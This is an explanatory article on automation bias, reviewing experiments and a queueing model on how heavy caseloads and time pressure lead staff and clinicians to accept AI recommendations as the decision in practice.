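# Automation bias under workload pressure: how AI advice becomes the decision, and how to detect the harm

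## What is automation bias, and when does advice become the decision?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aviation and industrial control. It has since become a concern in offices, because banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use AI systems to advise on individual cases that a member of staff formally decides. The safety of this arrangement depends on that person's ability to notice and reject bad advice. Someone with a long queue and a few minutes per case may not be able to do this, and the advice can then determine the outcome even though nobody authorised the system to decide.

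### Systems that advise

According to Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), full automation in fields such as justice and healthcare is often impractical or undesirable on safety, ethical or legal grounds, while purely manual work takes time and lets mistakes through. This is the usual reason for having the system advise on each case and a person decide.

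Advisory outputs come in several forms. A score assigns a number to a case. For example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant has a 12% chance of default, and a loan officer decides whether to approve the loan. A ranking puts cases in order. Recruitment software may sort 400 applications by predicted fit without rejecting any, but a recruiter who reads only the top 40 then turns down the other 360 applicants without reading their applications.

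Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals is an example of a recommendation. A person who disputes a benefits decision there gets a hearing before a referee, who then writes a ruling. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the state's employment department, describes an AI assistant that reads the hearing transcript and the documents, summarises them and recommends an outcome, while referees "retain full decision-making authority". The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published in March 2026 shortly before the planned launch, reported that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that the referee's review would add 10 to 30 minutes. The state's contract with Google, which runs the tool, required nine in ten of the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers.

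A summary shapes what a hurried reader knows about a case, even though it recommends nothing. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that staff with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Specialists had read every summary beforehand and withdrawn the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

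### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than this kind of AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described chemical plants and flight decks where human operators were left to monitor automated work. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An operator whose automatic system has run acceptably for a long time will therefore monitor it badly. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, engineers had installed the computer because it decided faster and took more into account than the operator could, so the operator could not verify its decisions as they happened, only judge whether they looked acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A caseworker is better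 placed than a plant operator because a paper file does not change while someone reads it, so the check is usually possible and the obstacle is the time it takes.

Research under the name "automation bias" grew out of work that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did with NASA in the 1990s. They distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a caseworker refuses a claim because the tool misread a one-off payment as a monthly wage. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker approves a claim that rests on a forged tenancy agreement because no warning appeared.

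An experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, tested what happens when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, following a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those six instructions. The participants were undergraduates playing a simulation for course credit, so the figures are weak evidence of how often trained professionals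 follow wrong advice.

The students might have read the instruments and discounted them, or they might never have looked. To find out which, Skitka ran three more studies in which people read a scenario that presented both sources of information side by side and stated how reliable each was. In one, participants imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. The preference for the computer disappeared. The average answer was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Skitka concluded that people misled by automation have mostly failed to look for other evidence, rather than finding it and giving it too little weight.

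Current definitions tend to blur this. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Skitka's scenarios suggest that the contradictory information often never reaches the person. If so, the effort needed to look for it matters a great deal, and in the scenarios looking took no extra effort. Effort also mattered in an experiment with 2,784 people that the report cites. Participants checking an AI system's annotations were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

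Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less because it has usually been right, as Bainbridge's operators did. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Researchers still disagree about whether to treat the two as separate, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably.

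Anchoring, the pull of a first number or suggestion on later judgement, can affect even someone who does check. A caseworker who has seen "refuse" on the screen may treat an unexplained bank transfer as hidden income, but might not have questioned it after seeing "approve". The timing of the advice can therefore matter as well as the time staff spend on the file.

### A test for a de facto decision

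AI advice is a de facto decision when it settles the outcome in practice, regardless of who signs off. The test is whether different advice would have changed the outcome if the case file had stayed the same.

D(x, a) is the outcome an office reaches on file x after its staff have seen output a. If a tool can recommend approval or refusal, it settled the case when D(x, approve) is approval and D(x, refuse) is refusal, because only the output changed. The person settled it if the outcome is the same whichever output appears, even if the person and the tool happened to agree. When the tool produces a score, the alternative output for this test is a score on the other side of the cut-off, and when it produces a summary, the alternative is a version that includes the passage the real one left out.

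Within one office, the tool's advice can become the decision for some claimants but not others. If staff thoroughly examine every recommended refusal but accept recommended approvals without checking them, a claimant who qualifies will get the benefit whatever the tool recommends. The tool's recommendation decides the outcome only for claimants who do not qualify.

A signature does not answer the question, because it would be on the form either way. The caseworker who read the whole file and agreed with the tool signs in the same place as the one who read only the recommendation. What the signature does establish is who held the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called that right formal authority and distinguished it from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Among the conditions that affect how much real authority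 subordinates have, they listed overload and urgency. Their subordinates were people, but a tool that has processed a file which its user has not read is in much the same position. (Statutes draw the line in their own terms, and an output can settle a case in fact without counting as the decision in law.)

Rules and assurances do not settle the question either. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a British minister's written reply to a parliamentary question, states that staff cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. That describes what staff are supposed to do. None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed after the pilot's second phase felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people cannot easily know what they would have decided after reading a different summary. The pilot's comparison group, which worked without summaries, provides better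 evidence. Quality reviewers upheld a similar share of the decisions they sampled in both groups. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults themselves.

Staff see one output and reach one decision for each file, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The test therefore requires comparing similar cases or giving the same case to different people. Skitka's experiment did this by presenting the same events with and without the aid.

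An office can fail the test while acting sensibly, because it is often reasonable to follow advice that is usually right. Skitka found that students with the aid did worse where it failed but better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Romeo and Conti describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Rejecting good advice is therefore also a failure. A de facto decision always raises the question of who is answerable for it, but the person it affects is harmed only when the output is wrong and nobody corrects it.

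### A benefits office in numbers

The office in this example is invented. Its figures are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of any real agency's performance.

| Feature of the invented office | Value |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 12 |
| Working minutes per caseworker per day | 360 |
| Share of cases in which the tool's recommendation is wrong | 6% |
| Time for a glance | 2 minutes |
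| Time for a full check | 15 minutes |
| Share of the tool's errors that a full check finds | 80% |

The tool recommends approval or refusal for every claim, and a caseworker signs the decision. The 12 caseworkers together have 4,320 minutes a day. A caseworker who only glances at a claim has time to read the recommendation and the front page, and we assume they catch none of the tool's errors. A caseworker who does a full check examines the underlying evidence and could reach a different result.

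The tool gets six out of 100 claims wrong. If caseworkers fully check all 100, they correct 4.8 of those errors on average and miss 1.2. If they only glance at each claim, all six errors remain.

Suppose the tool misreads a claimant's redundancy payment as a regular wage and recommends refusal, and the caseworker refuses after a glance. The same caseworker would have approved the same file if the screen had shown "approve", so the recommendation was the decision. With a full check, the caseworker has a four-in-five chance of finding the mistake. In the remaining fifth of such cases, the tool's error still determines the outcome, even though the caseworker has spent 15 minutes on the evidence.

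The recommendation is right for the other 94 claims. If a full check never overturns a correct recommendation, those claimants get the same result from a glance as from a full check, which takes 13 minutes longer per claim. The caseworker cannot tell beforehand which claims these are.

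## How far do professionals follow wrong advice, and does time pressure make it worse?

Skitka's participants were students playing a flight simulation. Researchers have since run similar experiments with working professionals, mostly in medicine, where they can identify wrong advice by checking it against a known diagnosis. Doctors in these experiments often followed wrong advice, even when they had plenty of time to check it. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Several experiments found that people rely more on advice when time is short. But pathology experts working under a time limit abandoned correct judgements for wrong advice no more often than they did without the limit.

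### Wrong advice with time to check it

Much of the early research concerned clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on particular patients, for example by interpreting a heart trace. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of this research, which found that erroneous advice made clinicians 26% more likely to make a wrong decision. This increase is relative, so clinicians who get 20 out of 100 cases wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with erroneous advice. The meta-analysis predates today's language models and pooled tasks as different as reading heart traces and administering drugs, so its average is a poor guide to any one kind of work.

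A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

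| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group corrected fewer than half. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

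*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives several reasons not to treat these figures as estimates of what happens in a clinic. The researchers simulated the AI system, and 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the ratings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so there is no unaided score for comparison. The gap between the two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

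*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) did include a comparison without advice. The researchers asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one harmful prescription, such as an excessive dose. For three patients, the software warned about the harmful prescription. For another three, it missed the harmful one and falsely warned about a safe one. The remaining three had no software checks. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the drug reference, which they could open from the same screens.

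Without the software, students missed the harmful prescription, an omission error, in 49.1% of scenarios. They missed it in 8.3% of scenarios when the software warned them correctly and in 77.8% when it failed to warn them. Students also made commission errors, leaving out a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7.4% of those without software.

The same figures show why people reasonably want such software. If the students' behaviour stayed the same, the software would have to miss the harmful prescription in about 59% of scenarios before they caught more of these errors without it. (That calculation leaves out the damage from false warnings.)

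Omission errors also occur among people who do the job every day. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

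Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because they can give reasons for the diagnosis they recommend. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

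Physicians who received flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with unaltered advice.

The averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors didn't lower scores in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors because they didn't consult the model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

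Haste is unlikely to be the main explanation. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, close to the 15 minutes a full check takes in the invented benefits office. Their training did not prevent the effect, but Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Wrong advice from people can do similar damage. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount whichever source was named.

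Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. GPT-4 is now an old model, and if newer models outperform their users by a wider margin, knowing when to accept their advice would matter more.

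### Advice on questions with no single right answer

Some decisions have no correct answer that a reviewer could look up. For example, two careful caseworkers could disagree about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline. Advice on such a question can still determine the outcome, even though it isn't wrong in the same way as a misread payslip.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested whether experts make the decisions that matter when an AI agent runs the numbers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this division of work as the usual assumption. In the study, 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped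 the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. The task was about an hour's work, according to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The analysis required four choices of method, such as which measure of productivity to use, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The specialists did not know about the coin flip.

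Specialists chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This comes close to directly applying the test for a de facto decision, because the researchers varied the advice at random while keeping the data the same. Specialists picked a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, so the agent's position determined at least 72% of these choices. Even specialists who had already taken a side often switched when the agent argued for the other one.

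The agent seems to have influenced the final recommendation mostly through the choices of method. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent's position on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence.

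The specialists' own accounts would not have revealed it either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews like those the Home Office held with users of its asylum summaries.

Both options in the trial were reasonable, so it does not show that experts follow bad advice. An expert with no strong preference between the two methods loses little by accepting a suggestion. The figures also cannot distinguish experts whom the agent persuaded from those who simply went along with it. Cornelißen also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

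### Pathologists under a ten-second limit

Unlike the experiments above, the study by Rosbach and colleagues compared people who had enough time with people who did not. It tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic testing, because a test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation.

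Each expert first estimated the percentage for 20 images without help. Two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with an AI model's figure on the screen. The figures were a real model's actual output, and they were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share. A negative consultation occurred when an expert who was correct in the first round saw an incorrect AI figure and switched to an incorrect estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

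The AI still helped on average. Without a countdown, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points in the first round to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI 67 times, and only 29 of those moves were right.

Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. In those consultations, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

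Both results are uncertain. Each average is based on 19 errors, which varied widely in size, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. If the errors are treated as independent, the difference of 8.4 points is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure has no effect on how often errors occur. With so few cases, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of roughly four percentage points, and a rise from 7% to 11% would matter a great deal in practice.

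There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more, so confidence was not a sign that someone had resisted the advice.

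Every expert worked alone first and then with the AI, and none did a second round alone for comparison. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without seeing any advice. Some of the 38 negative consultations may therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency, which could also hide a difference between the timed and untimed images.

### Other experiments on pressure

The effect of a time limit may depend on when people see the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles that required no medical knowledge. Participants used symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. One group saw an AI recommendation and explanation before deciding, a second saw the recommendation after making a first decision, a third had no AI, and a fourth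 got a random mix of these three arrangements.

In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without a timer. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first over-relied on it more than people in the other conditions, and they answered faster. This pattern did not appear without the timer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar order effect among physicians, who deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

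In Swaroop and colleagues' other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Participants changed how they used the AI when they first came under time pressure, then kept behaving in much the same way even when the timer was gone. The same could have happened in the pathology experiment, where each expert also worked both with and without a countdown, and some began with it. If they carried habits from the timed images over to the untimed ones, the results would understate the effect of time pressure. Staff in an organisation might also keep the shortcuts they learned during a backlog after it has cleared.

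The prescribing experiment tested two other kinds of workload. In some scenarios, Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a separate task that required them to find three pieces of information and remember them to calculate a dose. Other scenarios were more complex, with 17 pieces of information instead of six, and eight drugs to prescribe instead of three.

| Scenario | Missed the harmful prescription when the software gave no warning | Left out a safe drug after a false warning |
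|---|---|---|
| Simple | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Neither interruptions nor complexity significantly changed how often students made errors by following the software. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex scenarios were not hard enough. Without software, students missed 48.3% of harmful prescriptions in the complex scenarios and 45.8% in the simple ones, so the extra information barely made the task harder. The interruptions may have had little effect because half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had left off. Error rates also had limited room to rise, since when the software was wrong, almost four in five students missed the harmful prescription even in the simple scenarios. The students had ample time, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines.

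Other studies have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation under time constraints, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people relied on it less when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which time pressure sometimes raised reliance and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and when the pressure began. The experiments do not support a general claim that automation bias is more prevalent under time pressure, although van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, writes that reviews have confirmed this.

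### Why the results might differ

A person who is short of time may either accept the advice without checking it or ignore it. Suppose a caseworker has two minutes for a claim. If the tool displays the single word "refuse", accepting it is the quickest way to finish. If the tool produces a three-page analysis, the quickest way may be to ignore it and decide from the application form. The same deadline would increase reliance on the tool in the first case and reduce it in the second. This could explain why Rice and colleagues and Rieger and Manzey reached opposite results, though it is only a conjecture.

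Another likely factor is how hard the advice is to verify. Lyell and colleagues suggest this may explain why automation bias appears in some tasks and not others. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with finding abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot the software has marked on an image, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the finding in the International AI Safety Report that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more effort.

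If professionals avoid wrong advice by verifying it, a time limit should do the most harm when the check is feasible but slow. For example, a caseworker can go through six months of bank statements to see whether a payment was a wage if they have 15 minutes, but not if they have two. A deadline hardly affects a check that takes seconds, such as comparing a claimant's date of birth with the tool's version. More time also won't help if the file doesn't contain the evidence needed to test the advice.

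The pathology task may fall outside that middle range. Checking the AI's figure accurately requires counting the cells, which takes too long for routine work, so pathologists normally estimate by eye. The experts without a countdown probably did the same. They had more time to look, but may not have had a better method available. If so, the experiment only compared quicker and slower estimates by eye, and it would be weak evidence about offices where time pressure makes people glance at the AI's advice instead of checking it fully.

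More time also helps only if people take in what they see. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants followed wrong advice even though they had looked at all the information needed to reject it. Skitka, however, attributed most cases of following wrong advice to people not looking. Both failures appear to occur, and more time would help people who have not checked the information more than those who have read it with the tool's answer already in mind.

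The number of tasks may matter as well. Lyell and colleagues report that human factors researchers generally believed automation bias arises only when people handle several tasks at once, although some experiments, including their own, have found it in single tasks. Skitka's students had to follow a target while they watched the gauges, so checking the aid took time away from their other work. The pathologists had only one image to assess. A caseworker who is also answering the phone and dealing with urgent claims is more like Skitka's students, and a countdown on a single task does not reproduce those competing demands.

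A timer on each image also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a caseload. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting. Unused seconds on one timed image cannot go towards the next, whereas in a queue every minute spent on a thorough check delays another case, so a person has to decide repeatedly which checks to give up. A caseworker who accepts the tool's advice for months, and seldom hears that it was wrong, also has reason to check less over time. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show that process.

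### What laboratory error rates mean for practice

The experiments report figures as far apart as 7% and 80%, partly because they measure different things.

| Experiment | Share of wrong advice | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of suggestions in the main set | Wrong suggestions that radiologists did not correct | 54.5% to 80.2%, depending on experience |
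| Lyell and colleagues | Half of the scenarios with software | Harmful prescriptions missed when the software gave no warning | 77.8% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Half of the cases, for one of two groups | Fall in the average reasoning score across all cases | 14 percentage points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on many of the images | Correct judgements overturned, as a share of all AI-assisted estimates | 7% |

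The rate of negative consultations can be low even when the catch rate is also low. In the invented benefits office, the tool is wrong on six of every 100 claims. Suppose the caseworkers would have decided five of those six correctly on their own, but the tool's advice changes their minds on four of the five. Negative consultations then make up only 4% of all claims, but 80% of the claims where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement.

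Experiments also contain far more wrong advice than most organisations would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to measure. An office whose tool errs on 6% of claims should make fewer bad decisions in total, because it receives fewer wrong recommendations. But each error may be harder to catch. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias increases when automation is highly accurate, since people who rarely see a failure stop expecting one. A catch rate from an experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong could therefore overstate the catch rate in an office where 6% is wrong.

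Other features of experiments could make people more or less careful than they are at work. Participants know that researchers are studying them, but no patient or claimant suffers if they get a case wrong. They also often have less information than they would at work, as when the pathologists had no clinical background for their images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question when the advice looks odd.

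One trial in working clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a language model's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the clinical notes of physicians who had support from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is useful evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence on whether physicians follow wrong advice, because a comparison of all notes could easily miss a few cases in which a physician made an error by following the chatbot.

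Experiments are better at showing cause than at predicting rates. Qazi and colleagues assigned the flawed advice at random, so they could attribute the physicians' lower scores to the advice rather than to harder cases or weaker doctors. Making that attribution is difficult in a working office, where nobody plants errors and the correct outcome may never be known.

The range of catch rates is still a reason for an organisation to question how many errors its own checks catch. The invented office assumes that a full check finds 80% of the tool's errors, which leaves 1.2 wrong decisions per 100 claims. If its caseworkers corrected only 45.5% of the errors, as the very experienced radiologists did, 3.3 would remain. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, 4.8 would remain, even though the caseworkers had spent 15 minutes on every claim.

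## How does a heavy caseload turn a recommendation into the decision?

Those figures assume that caseworkers have 15 minutes for every claim. A caseworker with a 360-minute day can fully check only 24 claims. If 75 arrive, even a conscientious caseworker will only glance at most of them. The tool's recommendation then settles those claims, because the caseworker has seen nothing that could change the outcome. A heavy caseload can therefore turn advice into the decision in practice, even among staff who do not over-trust the tool.

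### The benefits office at different caseloads

Suppose the 12 caseworkers clear every claim on the day it arrives and choose at random which ones to check fully. If N claims arrive, glancing at each for two minutes takes 2N of the office's 4,320 minutes. A full check takes 13 minutes more than a glance, so the caseworkers can fully check (4,320 − 2N) ÷ 13 claims.

With 360 claims, the glances take 720 minutes. The remaining 3,600 minutes are enough for 277 full checks, or 77% of the claims. The tool gets 6% of claims wrong, or about 22. Caseworkers fully check 77% of those 22 and find the error in 80% of the ones they check, so they correct about 13 and about 8 remain uncorrected.

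With 900 claims, the glances take 1,800 minutes and leave time for 194 full checks, or 22% of claims. The tool now makes 54 errors, of which caseworkers correct about 9 and leave about 45 uncorrected. There are 2.5 times as many claims as before, but more than five times as many uncorrected errors. With 2,160 claims, the glances fill the whole day and caseworkers correct none of the errors.

| Claims per day | Full checks possible | Share of claims fully checked | Tool errors | Errors that survive |
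|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 288 | 100% | 17.3 | 3.5 |
| 360 | 277 | 77% | 21.6 | 8.3 |
| 900 | 194 | 22% | 54.0 | 44.7 |
| 2,160 | 0 | 0% | 129.6 | 129.6 |

The tool is equally accurate in every row, and a full check catches the same share of its errors. Surviving errors rise steeply because the office has no spare time beyond 288 claims a day. Each additional claim has a 6% chance of an error, and glancing at it takes two minutes away from checking the others.

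### What one check costs the rest of the queue

The office could instead check each claim fully before deciding it and let the rest wait. With 900 claims arriving and 288 decided each day, the backlog would grow by 612 daily, and people who need the benefit would wait longer and longer for it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off between errors and delay.

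In their model, tasks arrive at random and an AI system drafts an answer to each at almost no cost in human time. A team with a fixed amount of attention reviews the drafts. Errors that get past review can return later as extra work for the same team. The reviewer takes a quick look at each draft and decides how long to spend checking it, if any time at all. That choice depends on four quantities:

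- π is the probability, in the reviewer's judgement after the quick look, that the draft contains an error.
- K is the loss if an error gets through, including correction time, harm to the customer and legal costs.
- κ is the reviewer's skill at checking, meaning how quickly review time reduces the chance that an error remains.
- θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, which depends on how much it delays the other tasks.

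After a review of length r, the chance that an error remains is πe^(−κr). The reviewer chooses r to minimise θr + Kπe^(−κr), the value of the time spent plus the expected loss from a missed error. A review initially reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ, so it is worth starting only if that rate exceeds θ, which means π must exceed π* = θ ÷ (κK). Drafts that seem less risky than this go through unchecked. For riskier drafts, the best review time is ln(κKπ ÷ θ) ÷ κ. A higher θ therefore raises the threshold and shortens the reviews that still take place.

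Caseload acts through θ. In standard queueing theory, the average wait depends on ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. This factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. An extra minute on one case therefore adds far more to other people's waits when the team is nearly always busy. Bartolucci and Vivo set θ equal to the penalty for that added waiting, so the level of doubt that justifies a check rises as the team gets busier.

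The rule is simpler for the benefits office, because a full check there always takes 13 extra minutes and finds 80% of errors. The check is worthwhile if 0.8 × π × K is greater than 13 × θ. Suppose the office considers a wrong decision as bad as losing 300 minutes of staff time, so K is 300. When nobody is waiting, a minute of checking takes up only that minute, so θ is 1 and a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error, π, is above 5.4%. An ordinary claim has a 6% chance of an error, so it gets a full check. If the queue makes each minute twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 10.8%, and the same caseworker passes the same claim after a glance, despite caring just as much about claimants.

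In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, the chance of error above which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, even though the number of drafts stays the same. A draft with a 20% chance of error would then no longer get checked, although there are more errors to find. They point out that busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring harder cases as well as more of them.

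These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a workplace. The model treats the team as a single pool of attention, although many offices are short of senior staff in particular. It also assumes that the AI system's error rate stays fixed and that reviewers consider delays to the whole queue. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that more arrivals may not always raise the threshold, since reviewers who check less also free up time.

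In the model, checking less is a rational response to congestion, but this depends on whose losses count towards K. If a wrongly refused claimant gives up instead of appealing, the office loses nothing from the error. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI system looks cheaper than it is when its errors create work for people outside the organisation that measures its costs. An office that counted only its own losses could set a threshold that kept its queue manageable but was much too high for its claimants.

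Staff may also skip checks because their colleagues do, not only because they lack time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy one another's use of AI. Making verification easier did not end over-reliance in the simulation, because people still followed colleagues who did not verify. Making verification visible to others worked better. The model is also theoretical, with no field data, but it gives a reason to doubt that staff would return to full checks as soon as they had the time.

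### If staff can pick out the doubtful claims

The calculation for the benefits office assumed that caseworkers check claims at random. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, they check the ones that look risky, which can leave far fewer errors. At 900 claims a day, caseworkers have time for 194 full checks, far more than the 54 claims the tool gets wrong. If they could tell at a glance exactly which claims those were, they would correct 43 and miss 11, compared with 45 missed under random checking. With perfect selection, the office could handle about 1,550 claims a day before caseworkers ran out of time to check every claim the tool got wrong.

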